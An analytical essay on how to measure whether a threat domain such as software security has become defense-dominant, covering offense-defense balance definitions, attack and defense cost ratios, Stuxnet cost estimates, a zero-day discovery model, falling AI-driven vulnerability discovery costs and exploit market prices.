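# How to measure whether a threat domain has become defense-dominant

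## What it means for defense to dominate, and what a measure must show

A threat domain is a class of attacks that share targets and methods, such as breaking into software or releasing an engineered pathogen. The offense-defense balance in a domain describes how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to prevent or withstand an attack. The idea comes from the study of war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces it to a 1978 paper by the political scientist Robert Jervis, which argued that states have less reason to attack each other when technology helps defenders more than attackers. Security researchers later applied the idea to computer networks. Most of them think attackers have the advantage there, though Lohn finds no consensus.

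A domain is defense-dominant when even defenders with modest resources can usually stop attackers who don't vastly outspend them. A rural clinic that keeps intruders out with one part-time technician is therefore much better evidence of defense dominance than a large bank that does so with hundreds of security staff. Researchers have proposed judging how close a domain is to defense dominance by what attacks cost, what attack tools sell for, how often test attacks succeed, how quickly defenders repair flaws, how many flaws remain, and how much damage attackers do overall.

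### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Most of these numbers come from software security, and the Log4j case introduces the basic terms. Log4j is free code that Java programs use to keep records of events. For years it contained a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. An attacker who got a program to record a certain line of text could make the server fetch code from elsewhere and run it. Security researchers call this flaw Log4Shell. Besides programming mistakes, the *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls.

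On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Log4j. Until then it was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the product's maker. "Zero-day" can also mean an exploit for such a vulnerability, that is, the working code or procedure that takes advantage of it. A timeline from HHS, the US health department, dates the first known attack to December 1. Apache released a patch, a corrected version of the code, on December 5. Four days later an exploit appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and by December 12 the security company Check Point had observed about 400,000 attacks. A second vulnerability was then found in the corrected version, and Apache had to patch that too.

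After disclosure, Log4Shell was an n-day, a publicly known flaw that attackers can still use wherever the patch is missing. N-days can last a very long time. The US Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to stay in systems for perhaps a decade or longer, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure*. That looks right so far. *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, from Sonatype, a company that tracks open-source software, reports nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025, about 40 million of which still contained the flaw.

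The two categories are not always easy to tell apart. When attackers struck on December 1, Apache had known of the flaw for a week, but its users had no patch. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability but doesn't specify to whom it must be unknown, so two careful analysts could classify this attack differently. Zero-day totals therefore depend on how analysts classify such cases.

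Defenders can also learn how well protected they are before a real attack by bringing in a red team, which NIST's *red team* entry describes as a group authorized to imitate an adversary against an organization's defenses. Red teams may now consist of AI systems as well as people. In December 2021, a red team could have tried Log4Shell against its client's servers and reported which ones were still vulnerable.

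### Three definitions of the balance

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) wrote *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* to answer critics who said the balance had no agreed definition and couldn't be measured. They proposed dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a country has deployed $1 billion worth of forces and an invader would need $3 billion worth to get through, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio is better for the defender. Lohn cites a similar old rule of thumb for land war, based on troop numbers instead of money, that an invading force needs to be three times the size of the defending one.

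This definition yields a number and a clear test of success, since territory either changes hands or does not. Software has no such obvious test. Reading one employee's email and shutting down a power grid are both successful intrusions, but the cost of the first is a poor guide to the cost of the second. The ratio also leaves out what the attacker stands to gain.

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, puts the gain back in. The formula, as the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* gives it, sets two differences side by side:

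(value of the attack − cost of the attack) relative to (value of the defense − cost of the defense)

A high ratio of attack cost to defense cost deters only attackers who value success less than the attack would cost them. Slayton estimates that the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment cost the attackers more than the defenders, but both sides considered the nuclear program so important that neither was likely to dwell on costs.

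In reply to a reviewer, Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, also calls the balance "a dyadic, not systemic, variable", meaning it belongs to a particular pair of opponents with particular goals. This is because costs depend on how skillfully each organization manages complex technology, and skill varies enormously. Cyberspace includes both a well-run bank facing an amateur hacker and a neglected water utility facing a foreign intelligence service, and an average of the two describes neither. This view favors avoiding claims about cyberspace as a whole.

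A project at Columbia University makes claims of this kind. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) ask which side has more of the relative advantages across the entire system. They have reason to think that some advantages exist only at that level. For example, connecting computers exposed all of them to distant attackers at once. Vendors faced no real consequences for poor software. Thousands of organizations run the same code, such as Log4j, and so share its flaws.

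Slayton's objection holds against any single verdict on cyberspace, but defense dominance can also be a claim about many pairs of attackers and defenders. On that reading, attackers lose most of the contests that actually take place, including those where the defender has little money. Anyone who makes this claim must specify which attackers, defenders and goals it covers. Lohn doubts that one definition is feasible or even desirable, because people use the offense-defense balance to talk about money, damage, coercion and inconvenience. Two measures may therefore give different results simply because they measure different things.

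### From attacker supremacy to defender supremacy

Healey, Jain and Dab (2024), in *Is Defense Winning?*, lay the system-wide definition out as a scale.

| Position | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Defender supremacy | Attackers struggle to reach even simple goals, even when the target is a poorly resourced organization |
| Defender advantage | Attackers can succeed, but unpredictably and usually at high cost |
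| Balance | Neither side has more of the advantages |
| Attacker advantage | Defenders can succeed, but unpredictably and usually at high cost |
| Attacker supremacy | Even advanced defenders struggle to stop basic attacks and to keep attackers from doing substantial harm |

Before about 1970, in their account, computing largely favored defenders because machines stood in locked rooms and mostly trusted staff looked after them. Remote terminals and then networks shifted the advantage toward attackers, and according to a 1970s assessment they quote, no known red team had yet failed. Attackers have kept the advantage in recent decades.

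"Defense-dominant" means defender supremacy. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023 set a lower goal, which Healey and colleagues place at defender advantage. Advantage falls well short of supremacy, because a rich organization may be fairly safe while a poor one is not. Healey and Jain describe a "security one percent" that can afford robust protection, while too many others hover near or below a "cyber poverty line." Gains among the rich can raise every average without bringing the domain closer to supremacy. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects similarly uneven gains from AI, with the main defensive benefits going at first to the one percent and to customers of major AI companies and platforms, while old hospital equipment, home routers and much industrial machinery are left out.

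The scale has no units, so two honest observers could disagree about what counts as "high cost" and put the same year in different rows.

### Improving, ahead, and staying ahead

People who say defense is winning may mean that it is improving, so that attackers find their work harder this year than last. They may mean that it is ahead, so that attackers now fail more often than not. Or they may mean that it will stay ahead as attackers get better tools and bigger budgets, which lasting security requires.

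One of these claims can be true when another is false. Defenders who start far behind can improve for a decade and still lose most of the time, and defenders who lead today may be losing ground. Lohn thinks the direction of change matters more than who is ahead, since policy should push the balance toward defense wherever it now stands. That is sensible advice for choosing policies, but it is less useful for deciding whether a domain still needs emergency attention, which requires knowing the present position and how long it will hold. Healey and Jain include durability in their definition of winning, which is to shift advantages away from attackers and succeed in "making those advantages stick".

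In the current argument over AI, different claims about defense are easily confused. Alspach (2026), in *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months*, reports this prediction from Galina Antova, head of the security startup Kai, who concedes that attackers have the upper hand now. Antova sells defensive products, and no trend observed so far could establish her claim that defenders will stay ahead. Maschmeyer (2026), in *Deception and Detection*, makes a similar forecast. It holds that states that automate their defenses should enjoy a growing lead, because attack requires creative deception, which AI models do badly, and defense requires pattern recognition, which they do well. The premise about deception now looks weaker in at least one respect, because Healey cites evidence that phishing messages written by AI, which trick people into giving up access, outperform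 those of human red teams. Healey still expects long, precise espionage operations to remain difficult for attackers. But he foresees years of trouble from vulnerabilities that AI finds faster than anyone can patch them, and only after that, perhaps, software whose flaws defenders have all found and fixed.

British officials think attackers are gaining more from AI for now. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) describes the argument of Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre that an exploit either works or fails, which gives an automated attacker a clear signal to learn from. Defensive action often has no such signal, and a wrong move can break the system it was meant to protect. Martin adds that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since early summer, but no comparable rise in attacks had followed by September. This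 is consistent with defense improving, with defense being ahead, and with attackers not having caught up yet.

A defensive gain is time-buying when it delays successful attacks without removing the conditions for them. For example, anyone who installed the first Log4j patch on December 5 was safer than the day before and could hold off the exploits then in circulation, until the second vulnerability turned up. Before that discovery, a count of blocked attacks could not have distinguished the patch from a complete fix. Likewise, figures gathered across a whole domain during a delay reflect attackers with current tools and budgets, so they correctly show improvement and perhaps a defensive lead. Showing that security will last requires some knowledge of why attacks are failing and whether that reason will hold against stronger future attackers.

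### Four requirements

A measure has to cover the whole domain, not just one organization. Healey and Jain observe that most security statistics serve individual companies and the officers who buy products for them. A firm may learn whether its training worked from the share of employees who click on a fake phishing email, but not whether attackers in general are having a harder time. Schneier, in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, calls the Columbia framework the first set of metrics for how everyone is doing collectively. The poorest defenders are the hardest to cover because they are the least likely to buy the products that generate the data.

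It must be clear whether a rise in the measure is good or bad for defenders. Google counted 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50 percent more than the year before, and Healey and Jain ask whether that was good news or bad. Defenders may have been patching so fast that attackers had to use up fresh vulnerabilities, attackers may have had more vulnerabilities to use, or Google may have been looking harder. Healey and colleagues accept that many indicators are ambiguous alone and propose reading them in groups to check whether different sources point the same way. That works only if the sources go wrong for different reasons. If ten figures all rise when defenders look harder, together they provide no more evidence than one of them would.

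A measure has to account for how attackers adapt. If companies make passwords harder to steal, password thefts will fall, but attackers who switch to exploiting software flaws may do as much damage as before. The more narrowly the threat domain is defined, the more of these attackers will be wrongly counted as defeated. Adaptation also happens through selection. Rising costs drive out the weakest attackers and leave what Healey and Jain call "fewer but fiercer predators", so the number of criminal groups can fall while those that remain become more dangerous. They liken this to the Red Queen effect in biology, where a species has to keep evolving just to hold its place.

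Finally, a measure has to apply to attackers stronger than today's. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, gives one reason why present figures might not hold against them. The most powerful AI tools need a lot of computation. If that continues, defenders may be unable to afford to use them on everything they must protect, while attackers can still afford to use them against one part of it. A success rate measured against cheap tools would not show this. Testing a defense against attackers of several strengths would be more informative, because it could show whether the defense holds, weakens slowly or fails suddenly as the attacker's budget grows.

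## The cost of attack relative to the cost of defense

Comparing the two sides' spending seems to be the most direct test of defense dominance, since the definition already mentions attackers who vastly outspend their targets. Glaser and Kaufmann supplied a method for land war along with their formula. An analyst takes the defender's forces as given and works out the cheapest force that would take the territory, assuming that both sides use what they have as well as possible. This assumption keeps the analyst from attributing a general's mistakes to the weapons. Military staffs do similar calculations when they plan campaigns.

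In software, the same assumption would hide much of the problem. Slayton, in a brief for the Belfer Center, attributes most failures of cyber defense to poor management, so a ratio calculated for perfectly run organizations would make defense look easier than it is. A useful ratio has to reflect how defenders actually operate, including places like a rural clinic with one part-time technician.

### Three versions of the ratio

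"Cost ratio" can refer to at least three quantities:

Total cost ratio = all attackers' spending ÷ all defenders' spending

Average cost ratio = attackers' spending per successful attack ÷ defenders' spending per target

Marginal cost ratio = extra spending attackers need to regain their earlier success ÷ extra spending on defense

In each version, a higher ratio is better for the defender, and a ratio of 1 means the two sides' costs are equal. The total and average ratios are identical when one attacker beats one defender in a single contest, but they can differ when there are many targets.

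Suppose 1,000 clinics each spend $10,000 a year on security, or $10 million in all. A criminal group spends $2 million a year and breaks into 50 of them. The total ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 0.2, which appears to favor the group. But each break-in costs the group $40,000, four times what the victim spent, so the average ratio is 4. Now suppose every clinic spends another $1,000 on a stricter login system, or $1 million in all, and the group gets back to 50 break-ins by spending $300,000 more on ways around it. The marginal ratio is 0.3, so the login system was a poor purchase even though the clinics are expensive to attack.

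The total ratio can also fall when defense improves. If the clinics become so secure that the group gives up, its spending drops to zero and so does the ratio. An analyst who relied only on this ratio would wrongly conclude that attackers had gained the advantage.

### What belongs in the bill

Attackers often fail, and their failed attempts add to the cost of attack. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), who all have ties to security companies, examine a search in which the AI company Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview model about a thousand times. The search found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and several dozen others. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, and the whole search cost under $20,000. Spread over 24 to 48 findings, that is at most $417 to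 $833 each. The choice of figure can therefore make attack look cheap or expensive.

Failed attempts by human attackers are harder to find. Slayton points out that successful intruders rarely describe their false starts. Exercises haven't supplied this data either. In 2015 Slayton asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a breach took, and learned that the staff didn't count them because counting would have distracted the attackers.

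The cost of attack should also be measured by the cheapest route to the attacker's goal. Pesoli and colleagues note that someone who wants to compromise a software project may do better to buy stolen passwords, recruit an insider or set up a fake company than to develop a zero-day. If a vendor makes its product five times more expensive to exploit while a working password still sells for $500, the cost of attack remains about $500. Exploit prices, which some analysts use as a stand-in for attack cost, cover only one route.

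Attackers can lower their cost per victim by reusing an exploit. An exploit that costs $1 million to develop is expensive if a spy agency uses it on one embassy, but if it is used on 10,000 companies, it costs $100 per victim plus the expense of running the attacks. Defenders also share costs, since one patch from a browser maker can protect everyone who installs it, and one firewall stops many different intruders. Charging the firewall's whole price against a single attacker greatly overstates the cost of defense, but there is no obviously correct way to divide that price among attackers.

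Attackers' incentives also depend on the value of the target. The criminals in the clinic example will continue at $40,000 per break-in if the average ransom is $60,000. This comparison is easy in a few domains, such as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Anthropic built a test that scores AI systems by the dollar value of the funds they steal from such contracts in simulation. In November 2025, a real attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application, by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers. The comparison is harder for most other targets, such as a centrifuge hall, because they have no set price.

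### Stuxnet, costed twice

Stuxnet is a good test of whether anyone can measure the costs of attack and defense, because investigators have studied it more closely than almost any other attack. Two scholars estimated these costs and reached opposite conclusions.

*Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, estimated that the attack cost $4.7 million and the defense $34.3 million, or about seven defender dollars per attacker dollar. For the attack, Malone assumed ten people earning average US government information-security salaries for four years, included their computing costs and a single $20,000 centrifuge, and added 25 percent to the total for secrecy.

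Iran did not publish its security spending, so Malone estimated it as a share of Iran's annual nuclear budget. Malone put that budget at $440 million, the average of three guesses. Scaling US nuclear spending to the size of Iran's economy gave $224 million, and taking 9 percent of Iran's military budget gave $826 million. The third guess, $270 million, came from President Ahmadinejad's statement that a recent American increase was some 300 times Iran's entire nuclear budget. Malone then assumed that Iran spent 7.8 percent of its nuclear budget on security, the same share that the US nuclear security agency spent on protecting its nuclear facilities and materials.

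Small changes to these inputs have large effects. The 7.8 percent covers physical security, such as guards and fences, as well as computer security. Malone included both because both mattered in this attack, which had to cross from ordinary computers to an isolated plant. The American agency spent only about a quarter of one percent of its budget on information security, and the same share of Iran's would be $1.1 million. Malone also compared four years of attack costs with one year of defense costs.

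| Assumptions | Attack | Defense | Attacker dollars per defender dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malone's own | $4.7 million | $34.3 million | 0.14 |
| Information security only | $4.7 million | $1.1 million | 4.2 |
| Information security only, over four years | $4.7 million | $4.5 million | 1.0 |
| All security, over four years | $4.7 million | $137 million | 0.03 |
| All security for one year, attack at $200 million | $200 million | $34.3 million | 5.8 |

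The last row uses a low reading of Slayton's estimate that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. Malone's figure for defense is also in the tens of millions, so the two estimates differ almost entirely on the cost of the attack. Slayton's brief for the Belfer Center identifies intelligence as the main expense. To damage centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to know the methods and settings that controlled the pressure inside them, and engineers tend to carry such knowledge in their heads. Getting it required spies on the ground, and Malone's total does not include their cost.

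Slayton's account of the attack is more believable, but Slayton describes its cost figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, made largely to show how uncertain such figures are. If years of research on one famous case leave a range that wide, nobody should expect a reliable cost ratio for an ordinary intrusion that the victim never made public.

Malone and Slayton also disagree about whether the attack succeeded, which matters because a cost ratio should measure the cost of a successful attack. Malone writes that the attackers succeeded on every level. Slayton's brief calls Stuxnet relatively ineffective because it set Iran's program back by less than three months. Even so, the delay may have been worth the cost. Slayton estimates that both sides valued the program at around $10 billion a year, so a three-month delay would be worth about $2.5 billion, several times what the attack probably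 cost.

Stuxnet may not be representative of other cyberattacks. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, calls it a likely outlier, an enormous operation against a hardened and isolated plant. Slayton replies that influential cases deserve study even when they aren't typical. Both points are fair, so we can learn a good deal from Stuxnet about sabotaging machinery but little about stealing email.

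### Malone's other ratios

Malone's thesis also contains three ratios that are more informative about method than about cyberspace. Each is defender dollars per attacker dollar, so a higher number here is worse for the defender.

The lowest ratio of defense cost to attack cost is 1.32. Malone priced a minimal attack at $27,070 and a minimal defense at $35,625, using retail prices for equipment and standard American salaries for staff on both sides. Wages make up most of both totals. Malone assumed that the low-cost attacker works a quarter of the time at a US security professional's salary, so the result would change considerably if the attacker were a hobbyist or a criminal in a poorer country. Malone also assumed that attackers use free or homemade software and never buy a zero-day. The ratio compares only costs, and Malone's model does not establish that the $27,070 attack would get past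 the $35,625 defense.

Malone's ratio of defense cost to attack cost, 131, is meant to describe all American companies together. Malone took Symantec's report of 82 targeted attacks on companies per day and multiplied it by 5.7 million firms, as though each firm faced 82, to get 470 million attacks a day. Malone then timed a scanning program to see how many computers one person could probe, and concluded that there must be about 86,000 attackers. In the resulting model, companies spend on the order of $1.7 trillion on defense, which Malone concedes seems high. The ratio also depends on how the results are combined. Malone averaged two ratios, 88 for low-cost participants and 175 for high-cost ones, to get 131, but dividing total defense cost by total attack cost gives about 161. Halving the number of attackers would double any of these ratios, so a world with fewer attackers would look worse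 for defenders.

The estimated ratio of defense cost to attack cost is 424 for the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic for weeks and knocked the sites of government ministries, banks and news organizations offline. Malone estimated that renting the hijacked computers cost $72,000. The defense figure, $30.5 million, is a year's security spending by the government, two banks and three news organizations, and it also protected them against every other threat they faced that year. Counting only one month of that spending, to match the length of the attack, lowers the ratio to about 35. Flooding the websites was still cheaper than keeping them online, but the measured size of the attackers' advantage depends mostly on how much of the defenders' spending is counted.

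### Nitze's test

Anyone deciding whether to buy more defense can ignore some of these difficulties, because the decision doesn't depend on past spending. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, set conditions for building a shield against Soviet missiles. One was that the shield be "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that adding to it had to be cheap enough that the Soviet Union would have no incentive to respond with more missiles. Under this condition, the United States should build the shield only if the marginal cost ratio, as defined above, was greater than 1.

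A simple formula shows how a shield can do well on total cost and still fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, take it from a textbook on combat modeling. With *A* missiles attacking and *D* interceptors shared equally among them, and with each interceptor having a chance *P* of destroying its missile,

expected hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

where *Q* is the chance that a missile which gets past the interceptors hits its target. Say that *P* is one half and *Q* is 1, a missile costs $10 million and an interceptor costs $4 million. In each row of the following table the attacker has bought just enough missiles to keep the expected number of hits at 50.

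| Missiles | Interceptors | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Total ratio | Marginal ratio from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion | 2.5 | |
| 200 | 400 | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 1,200 | $4.0 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Nitze's test rules out buying the next 300 interceptors, even though the attacker has spent two and a half times as much as the defender at the start. Those interceptors cost $1.2 billion, and the attacker can offset them with 100 missiles for $1 billion, because every new missile forces the defender to assign several more interceptors. At $3 million an interceptor, the first expansion would pass the test, with $900 million of defense against $1 billion of attack. The second would fail, because $2.4 billion of interceptors would face $2 billion of missiles.

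The test is a limited measure of dominance. It concerns whether an arms race is worth entering, so a missile shield can pass even if 50 missiles still get through. It also assumes that the opponent cares about the expense, and Slayton doubts that anyone involved in Stuxnet did. For software, the marginal ratio is also hard to estimate because criminals don't disclose their spending. Estimating it for a new login system, for example, requires knowing how much they would have to spend to return to their earlier success rate.

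### How the ratio changes as spending grows

In the missile table, the balance shifts toward offense as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked whether this pattern holds generally, and found reasons to expect that for zero-days, more spending by both sides would favor defense, at least eventually.

Garfinkel and Dafoe start with a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the success an attacker can expect when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Success might mean territory, stolen data or missiles on target. An analyst can fix the level of success and find the ratio of spending needed to reach it, as Glaser and Kaufmann did, or fix the ratio and find how well the attacker does. Either way, the answer can depend on *D*. Garfinkel and Dafoe observe that this was already true of Glaser and Kaufmann's definition, though Glaser and Kaufmann hadn't emphasized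 it.

For zero-days the model is short. A system contains *N* vulnerabilities. Both sides look for them at random, and one unit of effort finds one vulnerability. The defender fixes whatever it finds. After the defender has found *D* of them, the share still open is (*N* − *D*)/*N*, and since the attacker's discoveries are a random sample, the same share of those is still usable:

expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

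as long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*. The table works this out for a system with 100 vulnerabilities.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker matches it | Attacker's effort for one expected zero-day | Cost ratio for one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0 | no amount is enough | none |

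If the attacker and defender each find 10 of 100 flaws, they will on average have only one in common, leaving the attacker with nine that the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 usable flaws. Beyond that point, the number falls because more of the flaws the attacker finds have already been fixed, and it reaches zero when each side finds all 100. They call this saturation and compare it to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is of little use because an invader can walk around it, so doubling the spending much more than doubles the protection.

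A ratio measured at one level of spending may not hold at another. The same ratio can also describe opposite situations. It is 0.11 both for a defender who has found 10 flaws and has hardly begun, and for one who has found 90 and is close to complete protection.

The two defenders have very different marginal ratios. If the defender goes from 10 units to 15, the attacker needs only 0.07 units more to expect one zero-day, a marginal ratio of about 0.01. If the defender goes from 90 to 95, the attacker must go from 10 to 20, a marginal ratio of 2. The second defender comfortably passes Nitze's test, though the overall cost ratio is still only 0.21. In this model, the marginal ratio therefore indicates that security is approaching well before the overall ratio does.

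### Does the model fit real software?

The attacker is left with no zero-days only when the number of flaws is fixed. But programmers keep writing code, and new code has new flaws. Suppose they add 20 flaws during the search, and each side still puts in 100 units of effort. The defender now finds 100 of the 120 flaws, and the attacker expects about 17 zero-days instead of none. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than developers introduce them. The evidence is mixed on whether any real program has come close to running out of flaws.

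Another assumption is that the hundredth flaw is as easy to find as the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern still holds with diminishing returns. It does, but the defender may have to wait a long time to benefit. If each unit of effort instead finds 1 percent of the flaws a side has not yet found, the attacker has about 23 zero-days after each side invests 100 units, compared with none in the original model. Getting that down to one takes about 460 units from each side. A domain could therefore be moving toward defense dominance and still be far from safe at any budget that defenders can afford.

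The model also treats the two searches as independent. If attackers and defenders use the same AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap helps the defender. But it helps only if the defender finds and fixes the shared flaws before the attacker can use them.

The model's weakest assumption may be that finding a flaw removes it. Log4j users were still downloading vulnerable copies four years after the patch. Suppose defenders find all 100 flaws, but their repairs reach only 60 percent of machines. Attackers who also know all 100 will find 40 still open on an average machine. In the original model, the number of open flaws known to attackers peaks when each side has found half the flaws, then falls to zero. Here it peaks at about 42, when each side has found roughly 83 flaws, and falls only to 40. If repairs reached half the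 machines or fewer, it would not fall at all. The model leaves out flaws that already have a patch, called n-days, but attacks that use them harm victims just as much.

Missile defense fails a different condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could ever saturate the sky around it, since its interceptors would get in one another's way. They conclude more generally that more spending eventually favors defense wherever a fully covered point is safe and the defender can cover every point. A domain that fails one of these conditions might still turn toward defense for another reason, but the model doesn't show that it will. Anyone applying the model to another threat domain should check both conditions first.

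### Cheaper discovery in 2026

In this model, better tools have the same effect as bigger budgets, because each dollar finds more flaws. If both sides had the same tools and could act on what they found, they would move down the table together.

Finding vulnerabilities has become cheaper. Xint, which sells AI systems that do this, tested seven generally available models on a serious flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the best model at first ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24, about a tenth of the July cost. Xint dates the failed attempt to May in one place and to eight months before publication in another, so the speed of the early progress is unclear.

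The drop from $350 to $4 does not show an 80-fold fall in the cost of discovery, because the $350 attempt failed. Xint also chose a flaw that it already knew was there. Before this test, Pesoli and colleagues argued that the cost of finding a known flaw is a poor guide to the cost of an open search, since an attacker who doesn't know where to look also pays for every fruitless run. And because Xint sells discovery tools, it has a reason to advertise cheap attacks. None of this makes the trend doubtful, but $4.24 is not yet the price of finding a new flaw in Chrome.

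Other results support this. Forkast, a trade news outlet, reported in July that the security company Quantro used AI agents to produce working demonstrations of exploits, with a median computing cost of $2.83 and a median time of 11 minutes. These were controlled tests, and the figure excludes the rest of the work in a real attack. That work can be substantial, as an earlier experiment with Firefox shows. Pesoli and colleagues report that Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two crude exploits, which worked only in a test version of the browser with some security features removed. Firefox's other defenses would have stopped them.

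What cheaper discovery does to the cost ratio depends on everything else the two sides pay for. If finding a flaw costs both sides *c*, the attacker's other expenses are *a* and the defender's are *d*, the ratio is

(*c* + *a*) ÷ (*c* + *d*)

and as *c* approaches zero the ratio approaches *a* ÷ *d*. Say discovery once cost $50,000, and the defender spends $2,000 on checking and repairing each flaw. If turning the flaw into a working attack costs $5,000, the ratio rises from about 1.06 to 2.5 as discovery becomes free. If it costs $500, the ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.25. The same fall in the price of discovery helps the defender in one case and the attacker in the other.

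The defender's remaining costs therefore matter a great deal, and they have not fallen as fast. Pesoli and colleagues divide them into checking that a reported flaw is real, judging how dangerous it is, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing the fix. When Anthropic used an AI model to search Firefox, it sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's maker, which accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking alone would cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability if an expert spent half an hour to two hours on each report and charged $100 to $250 an hour. The times and rates are assumptions, not Mozilla's figures. Even the lowest estimate is about 60 times what Xint paid to find the V8 flaw.

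Mozilla coped well with a much larger number of security bugs. It fixed 423 in April 2026, and credited Mythos with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. But it already had systems for testing, sorting duplicate reports and releasing patches, which most defenders lack.

Xint wrote in August that AI was finding more bugs than teams could patch and that automatic repair still needed engineers to supervise it. In a November case study, it reported that the red team at the carmaker Kia was fixing 50 percent more vulnerabilities with the same number of people. If the team's other work stayed the same, the labor per fix fell by a third. Xint has an incentive to make this gain look large, but it is small next to a tenfold fall in the cost of discovery over two months.

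Volunteers who maintain free software are in a harder position. Pesoli and colleagues point out that these volunteers check and repair flaws on nights and weekends, and that even a false report can take up hours of an expert's time. An analyst who counts only money spent will leave out this unpaid work, and will therefore find defense cheapest where volunteers provide it.

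## Prices paid for software exploits

Attackers rarely disclose what they spend, but some buy exploits, and a few of the prices have become public. If a government pays $1 million for an exploit that opens a certain phone, it seems reasonable to conclude that breaking into that phone costs about $1 million. Schechter (2002) set out an early version of this idea in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defining a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it, and proposing to measure it with cash rewards.

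Suppose a software company offers $50,000 for the first working exploit against a rival's browser, and somebody claims the money. A criminal could have bought that exploit for the same price, so the rival's cost to break is at most $50,000. The company then offers $50,000 for every vulnerability reported in its own browser, and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less would have a reason to report it, so the company can say that its own cost to break is at least $50,000. Schechter suggests starting with a small reward and raising it gradually to avoid overpaying for the easy flaws.

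The minimum is valid only if skilled people know about the reward, trust the company to pay and are willing to sell to it. A software maker's public reward program comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the market in which governments buy exploits does not.

### How an exploit reaches a buyer

*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which draws on interviews with about thirty specialists, reports that an exploit for a widely used product can take six to eighteen months of full-time work. Phones and browsers have several layers of protection, so buyers usually want a full chain, a set of exploits that together get through all of them. If the manufacturer fixes one of the flaws the chain relies on, the chain stops working until the exploit developers find a replacement.

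Researchers who don't know any government officials usually sell through a middleman. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* distinguishes brokers, who often pass on a single component, from resellers, who bundle several products with training and support. An exploit may go through several brokers, each adding a markup, and the final buyer may never learn who wrote it. Markups vary widely. The NATO Association of Canada describes a broker known as the Grugq who charged a 15 percent commission on about $1 million of sales in 2012. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* describes brokers who buy from hobbyists and resell for ten times as much. At a tenfold markup, the final price mostly reflects what the buyer can afford.

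Exclusive rights to an exploit can cost more than a non-exclusive copy. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a catalogue that AI agents compiled from court records, leaks and news reports, includes a criminal forum's listing for an exploit against FortiOS, the software on a common brand of firewall. The seller asked about $30,000 for a copy and about $60,000 for exclusive rights. Mark Dowd, who founded the exploit developer Azimuth Security, says in Security Cryptography Whatever's *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024) that government agencies used to tolerate non-exclusive sales but increasingly object, because another customer's carelessness can expose the exploit. A non-exclusive price can understate what the developer earns. For example, a developer who sells one exploit to five agencies for $400,000 each earns $2 million.

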